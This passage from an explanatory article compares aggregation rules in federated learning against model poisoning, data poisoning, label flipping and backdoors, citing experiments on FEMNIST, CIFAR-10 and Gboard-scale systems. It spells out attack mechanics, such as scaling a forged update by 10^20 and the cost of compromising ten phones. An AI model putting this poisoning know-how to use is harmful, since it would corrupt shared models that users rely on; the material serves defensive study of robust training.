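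However, the noise also makes honest updates differ more, so malicious updates are harder to detect. If clients add independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of $d$ parameters, the variance among honest updates rises by about $d\sigma^2$. The bound on an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule's error then rises by about $\kappa d\sigma^2$. If all $n$ clients are honest, plain averaging partly cancels the noise, which adds an error of only $d\sigma^2/n$. For 100 clients and $\kappa = 0.5$, the increase in the robust rule's bound is 50 times the error added under plain averaging. This helps explain how privacy noise could eliminate a robust rule's entire advantage over undefended FedAvg in one of the experiments described earlier.

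Giskard adds noise to the counts instead of the updates. If the privacy setting $\rho$ for one search is 1 and the search takes nine counts, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.1. That much noise would make the median of ten clients meaningless but would hardly affect the median of a million. The privacy guarantee has to cover every parameter and every round, so a real system would need considerably more noise.

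Trusted execution environments, which Gboard already uses to train on encrypted examples, could avoid most of this cryptography. A program inside the isolated hardware could decrypt the updates, run Krum or a median on them, and release only the result. Clients would then have to trust the hardware and the published program, and Krum or the median would lose as much accuracy as it does on an ordinary server.

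## Whether plain averaging fails against realistic attackers

Blanchard and colleagues' lemma proves that one client can set the average to any value, but it does not prove that an attacker could do this to a real system. To do so, the attacker must be able to send any vector and control enough clients for the server to select at least one. The server must also accept updates of any length, and the damage must last.

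Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts and Google make the main case that real attackers rarely succeed, calling federated learning on phones "highly robust" even with plain averaging. They have good evidence of robustness against attackers who poison data. The same is true of attackers who forge updates to lower accuracy, provided that the server limits the length of updates. The evidence is much weaker if the server sets no limit.

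### What it takes to control a client

To send an arbitrary vector, an attacker has to break into a phone and change its training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25, and the attacker must then get around its operating system's protections. An attacker could also rent or build a network of hijacked phones, but the malicious code would have to evade malware scanners and Android's checks for tampering. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the code working whenever the app changes. They could make money more directly through stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware.

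For these reasons, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it plausible for an attacker to control at most 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, which requires no break-in. Earlier attack papers assumed up to 25%, which would be 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. An insider at the app's developer might control that many, but could probably take over the server as well.

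The two limits are judgements based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of compromised phones. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) treats any share of compromised clients from 0.01% to 10% as practical. The cost of compromising a fixed percentage also depends on how many users an app has. At $25 per phone, compromising 0.01% of a billion phones costs $2.5 million, but for an app with 100,000 users, 0.01% is ten phones, which cost $250. An attacker could therefore afford to compromise a much larger share of the smaller app's users.

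The limits also assume that the operator keeps out fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. The advice is sensible, but fake accounts are a real problem. The paper cites a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion of them in 2019.

An attacker who controls a phone still can't see the honest clients' updates, which it needs to move the average to an exact value. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed federated learning platforms, consider collecting these updates impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss its own upload deadline.

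### How much accuracy plain averaging lost

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the limits they had set on three datasets. They divided FEMNIST's handwritten characters among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, among 5,000. The server selected 50 clients per round on FEMNIST and 25 on the other two.

In the data poisoning attacks, compromised clients trained on wrong labels. One version changed labels by a fixed rule, and the other used the label to which a model trained by the attacker assigned the lowest probability. Each compromised client had 20,000 to 50,000 such examples, while an average honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. The extra examples made the poisoned updates larger and more harmful.

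In the model poisoning attack, a compromised client trained its copy of the model to increase the loss and then multiplied the update by a huge number, such as $10^{20}$. The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
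| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning did little harm, even with implausibly large amounts of false data. But model poisoning lowered accuracy by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase, which is hard to reconcile with the description "highly robust". Elsewhere in the same paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues call a smaller fall on FEMNIST, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a production system.

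The FEMNIST figures are also uncertain. The table uses those in the paper's introduction, but the paper's results section gives a loss of about 2 points from model poisoning and 5 from data poisoning. The model poisoning results on the other datasets are hard to interpret because 0.01% of 1,000 or 5,000 clients is less than one client (0.1 and 0.5, respectively).

### Why small shares don't protect an unlimited average

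The reported accuracies are the highest each model reached in any round. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that under model poisoning, the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one compromised client. The best accuracy may therefore come from a round before the attack began.

The FEMNIST run had 500 rounds of 50 clients, or 25,000 client selections. If each selection has a 0.01% chance of picking an attacker, there is about an 8% chance that no attacker ever takes part. In the other 92%, an attacker would ruin the model before training ended. An operator who tests the model regularly and keeps earlier versions could go back to a good one, but would have to find a way to exclude the attacker before continuing.

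Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to random client selection, since most rounds include no attackers when attackers are rare. Whether this holds depends on the number of clients selected per round. The table shows how soon an attacker controlling 0.01% of clients would first take part.

| Training run | Clients per round | Chance that a round includes an attacker | Average wait for the first attacker |
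|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and Purchase | 25 | 0.25% | 400 rounds |
| FEMNIST | 50 | 0.5% | 200 rounds |
| Gboard's Japanese model | 6,500 | 48% | 2 rounds |

On a system the size of Gboard's, random selection would therefore offer almost no protection. This is consistent with experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, in which selecting more clients per round made model poisoning more effective against plain averaging but not against the other rules.

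An attacker wouldn't need to control even 0.01% of the phones. About 24% of the phones available during Gboard's Japanese training contributed at least once. If an attacker's phones were typical, each would have about a one in four chance of taking part, and with ten phones, which cost about $250 in total, there would be a 94% chance that at least one took part. If the server accepted an update multiplied by $10^{20}$, dividing it by 6,500 in the average would still leave a number large enough to destroy the model.

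Gboard isn't exposed to this attack because its differential privacy method caps the length of each update. So whether a federated system on phones can withstand model poisoning depends mainly on whether the server caps update length, and much less on whether attackers control 0.01% or 1% of the clients.

### What simple limits achieve

In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point against norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean at the shares of compromised clients they consider plausible. Even with 1% of clients compromised, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. In the norm clipping tests, the attacker knew the clipping limit and scaled its updates to exactly that norm.

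Clipping was about as effective as the more complicated rules, although it needs little more computation than averaging. With 10% of clients compromised, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping on FEMNIST and about as much on CIFAR-10. But in a test of slow poisoning, where 0.1% of clients sent forged updates over 5,000 rounds, clipping lost up to 5 points of accuracy while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost none.

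Limiting how many examples each client trains on was enough to defend plain averaging against data poisoning. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, attackers who made up at most 1% of clients had a negligible effect, even with up to 1,000 times as much data as an average client. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average a realistic maximum, partly because a phone can't process much more in a short round. The phone's software would have to enforce the limit, so an attacker who has replaced that software can ignore it.

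These results strongly suggest that an operator of a large phone system doesn't need Krum or a median to prevent a general loss of accuracy, but they don't show that the operator can do without any limit.

Servers could often check the length of each update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that secure aggregation would hide their scaled update from the server, but more than half of the industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed don't offer it. On those platforms, the operator could reject an update that is thousands of times longer than the rest.

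### Damage that lasts

An attacker who ruins the model will probably have little lasting effect, because the operator will notice and restore an earlier version. A small loss of accuracy may last longer, and a competitor might find it worth causing. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

Backdoors can also last, since overall accuracy stays normal and honest training may not correct the model's behaviour on rare inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted attacks instead of backdoors because untargeted attacks affect every user, can go unnoticed and are harder to carry out, so their conclusions don't extend to backdoors. In an appendix, they acknowledge that simple label changes can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, whereas an untargeted attack using label changes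 has no effect even on an undefended system.

Earlier experiments suggest that their limit of 0.01% would not rule out backdoors under plain averaging. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit test, the eight clients that planted backdoors were exactly 0.01% of the total, though clipping, which limits the length of updates, would have made their attack harder. Wang and colleagues' backdoors survived clipping, but their attackers made up at least 0.5% of clients, five times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible even for data poisoning. Backdoors are therefore a clear danger to a server that doesn't clip updates, but the evidence is less clear for one that does and has very few attackers.

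### When attackers can only change labels

Many attackers can't change the training software. Users who want spam to get through a filter, for example, may only be able to mark spam as legitimate. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved that plain averaging can have a better guarantee than robust rules against such attackers.

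Trimmed means and medians can do more damage by removing honest phones' values than false labels do to a plain average. Suppose ten phones train a model to choose between "color" (0) and "colour" (1). Seven phones in Texas send 0 and two in Yorkshire send 1. A third Yorkshire phone also sends 0, because its owner has changed every "colour" in its training data to "color". The average of the nine honest phones is 2/9, or 0.22, and the average of all ten is 0.20. A trimmed mean that cuts one value at each end gives 0.125, and the median gives 0.

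This works because the poisoned phone can't send −59. Peng and colleagues assume that, for every possible model, the gradient of a poisoned client lies at most a distance $A$ from the honest clients' average gradient. If a share $\delta$ of the clients is poisoned, $\bar g$ is the average honest gradient and $\tilde g$ the average poisoned one, the error of the plain average is

$$(1-\delta)\bar g + \delta\tilde g - \bar g = \delta(\tilde g - \bar g)$$

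Its length is at most $\delta A$. A Byzantine client can make $A$ as large as it likes, so the assumption fails for model poisoning.

The error of a robust rule depends on how much the honest clients differ. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the honest average. Peng and colleagues call a rule $\rho$-robust if its error is at most $\rho\xi$. They prove that if a fraction $\delta$ of the clients is poisoned, and $\delta$ is at most a third, no rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$. With 10% of clients poisoned, the error bound is $0.1A$ for plain averaging and at least $0.125\xi$ for any robust rule. Averaging has the better bound if $A$ is less than $1.25\xi$, as in the spelling example, where $A$ is 0.22 and $\xi$ is 0.78.

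### The theorem and its conditions

Peng and colleagues analysed training in which each client sends the momentum of its gradients. With $\ell$ for the honest clients' average loss, they proved that plain averaging over $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell(w_t)\|^2 = O(\delta^2A^2) + \text{terms that vanish as } T \text{ grows}$$

For a robust rule, $\rho^2\xi^2$ replaces $\delta^2A^2$, with the same constant in front. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$ unless it knows which clients are poisoned. Plain averaging therefore has the best possible order of error whenever $A$ is no larger than the order of $\xi$, whatever share of the clients is poisoned.

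The next table shows how the bounds grow with the share of poisoned clients if $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size. It leaves out constants, so it can't be used to rank the rules at a single share. The FABA rule repeatedly removes the update furthest from the average.

| Rule | Order of the error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.01\xi^2$ | $0.09\xi^2$ |
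| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | $0.016\xi^2$ | $0.56\xi^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | $0.020\xi^2$ | $9\xi^2$ |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | $0.1\xi^2$ | $0.3\xi^2$ |

Whether $A$ is bounded depends on the model. Peng and colleagues proved that it is bounded for softmax regression, a simple classifier that gives each class a probability. The gradient for one example is the input multiplied by the differences between these probabilities and the label, none of which can exceed 1. A false label can therefore change the gradient's direction but can't make it arbitrarily large. They also proved that $A$ is at most of the order of $\xi$ when each honest client holds a class that no other honest client has and the inputs on poisoned and honest clients are of similar size. They measured $A$ and $\xi$ for neural networks and found the same pattern.

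The theorem also assumes that each client takes one step per round and that all clients hold the same number of examples. In FedAvg, clients with more data can send larger updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting the number of examples per client, which also helps bound the disturbance.

### Experiments with one poisoned client in ten

Peng and colleagues trained models with ten clients, one of which had false labels. This 10% share is 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for data poisoning. They used softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and a larger network on CIFAR-10. When each client held a single class, plain averaging was the most accurate rule in all three cases, though it was less accurate than without an attack. It generally remained the most accurate with two or three poisoned clients.

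When the clients had similar data, the robust rules had little variation among honest clients to remove, so averaging had no advantage from keeping it. Averaging was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression on MNIST.

The experiments also varied how uneven the data was and what share of the poisoned client's labels were false. The table gives accuracy for the small network on MNIST, with more uneven data in lower rows. LFighter defends against false labels by grouping similar gradients and discarding the group that looks poisoned.

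| Dirichlet parameter | False labels | Average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | all | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |

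Averaging performed best on the most uneven data, but it trailed the best defence by 11 points at both 0.1 and 0.03. Someone choosing an aggregation rule would need to know how uneven the clients' data are, which the server can't observe directly.

The last two rows also show that false labels lowered the accuracy of averaging by 9.5 points, compared with 7.5 for the trimmed mean and 5.2 for LFighter. Averaging was still the better choice on these data because it was more accurate before the attack.

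### Data poisoning without a bound

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. It concludes that protection against Byzantine clients is not excessive even if real attackers can only poison data.

They proved that the lower bound for Byzantine clients keeps its order when the $f$ bad clients can only falsify their data. With $G^2$ and $\mu$ as before, every algorithm of the usual kind still has a remaining error of at least the order of

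$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}$$

on some problem. They then proved that momentum with a trimmed mean achieves this order even against Byzantine clients, provided that the Byzantine share stays clearly below one half. By this measure, protection against the stronger attacker costs nothing extra.

The two results differ because Farhadkhani and colleagues put no limits on the false data. Their proof uses a squared-error loss, under which extreme data produce extreme gradients. The model that predicts message length for Ann, Ben and Cara also uses squared error. If Cara's data falsely listed all 20 of her messages as a million words long, one local step would move the shared prediction from 3.8 to about 40,000 words, even though her phone followed the procedure exactly. A next-word model chooses from a fixed list of words, so false text affects it much less.

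Plain averaging is a reasonable choice against poisoned labels in classification if clients differ greatly, but a poor one in regression unless the software rejects impossible values.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also compared a few fully poisoned clients with a little poisoned data on every client. If a share $b/m$ of each client's examples is false and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradients within a client, the best possible order of error is

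$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}+\frac{b}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Concentrating a given share of false data on a few clients does more harm than spreading it across many if clients differ more from one another than the examples within each client do.

### Byzantine clients and performance on new data

Farhadkhani and colleagues' result suggests that Byzantine clients do no more harm than data poisoners once the server uses a good robust rule, but experiments had often shown them doing more. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this difference by generalisation, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data.

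They measure uniform stability, which is the most that replacing one honest training example can change the loss on any example. A model that depends heavily on one example is likely to do worse on new data. For convex losses and a robust rule that averages the $n-f$ most consistent gradients, they proved that data poisoning adds instability of order $f/(n-f)$. Byzantine clients add instability of at least order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ when they make up at least a third of all clients. With six attackers among 15 clients, these expressions are 0.67 and 1.41.

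Byzantine clients do more harm than data poisoners because they can react during training, while data poisoners have to choose their false data before it starts. In the proof, Byzantine clients send values that make the rule discard half of the honest clients' values, which pushes the model in one direction. They also watch the honest messages. If a single honest example changes, they switch to sending huge values, which the rule discards, and training produces a very different model.

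This is a reason not to apply Peng and colleagues' result on false labels to attackers who can forge updates. The lower bound requires a third of the clients to be Byzantine, so it has little bearing on phones. For smaller shares of Byzantine clients, Boudou and colleagues have an upper bound but no matching lower bound. They also analysed a robust rule, so their result doesn't show how plain averaging compares.

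### Hospitals, banks and open training runs

When organisations train a model together, every client takes part in every round, so random selection gives no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that a bank or hospital is hard to take over. An attacker would have to stay inside its systems throughout training and alter how they work, whereas a data thief needs only brief access. A dishonest member would risk breach-of-contract claims or criminal charges.

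They tested data poisoning by the organisations' users, such as bank customers who supply false records. One test spread the poisoners across 50 organisations, and another concentrated them in a few. Plain averaging lost almost no accuracy in either test. However, each of 50 organisations has little influence on the average, unlike the largest hospitals in the small collaborations that Malkani tested.

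Contracts also don't prevent accidents. An honest hospital that exports its records with two columns swapped sends harmful updates in every round. Limiting the length of updates would reduce the damage with little downside, whether the harmful updates are accidental or malicious.

The opposite case is a training run that anyone with a computer can join. Participants run the software on their own machines, so they can forge updates without breaking into anything, and one person may register many times. Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits don't apply here. If 100 honest machines take part, an attacker needs only 11 registrations to make up about 10% of the total, and can make them all from one machine unless the organisers check. All four conditions for a successful attack could hold at once, so plain averaging without limits would be unsafe.

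The evidence on both sides comes from simulations. Shejwalkar and colleagues used public datasets because the data in real federated systems is proprietary. Reports of attacks on deployed systems would be better evidence, but a lack of reports would prove little, since an operator may never notice a backdoor or a drop in accuracy of a few points.
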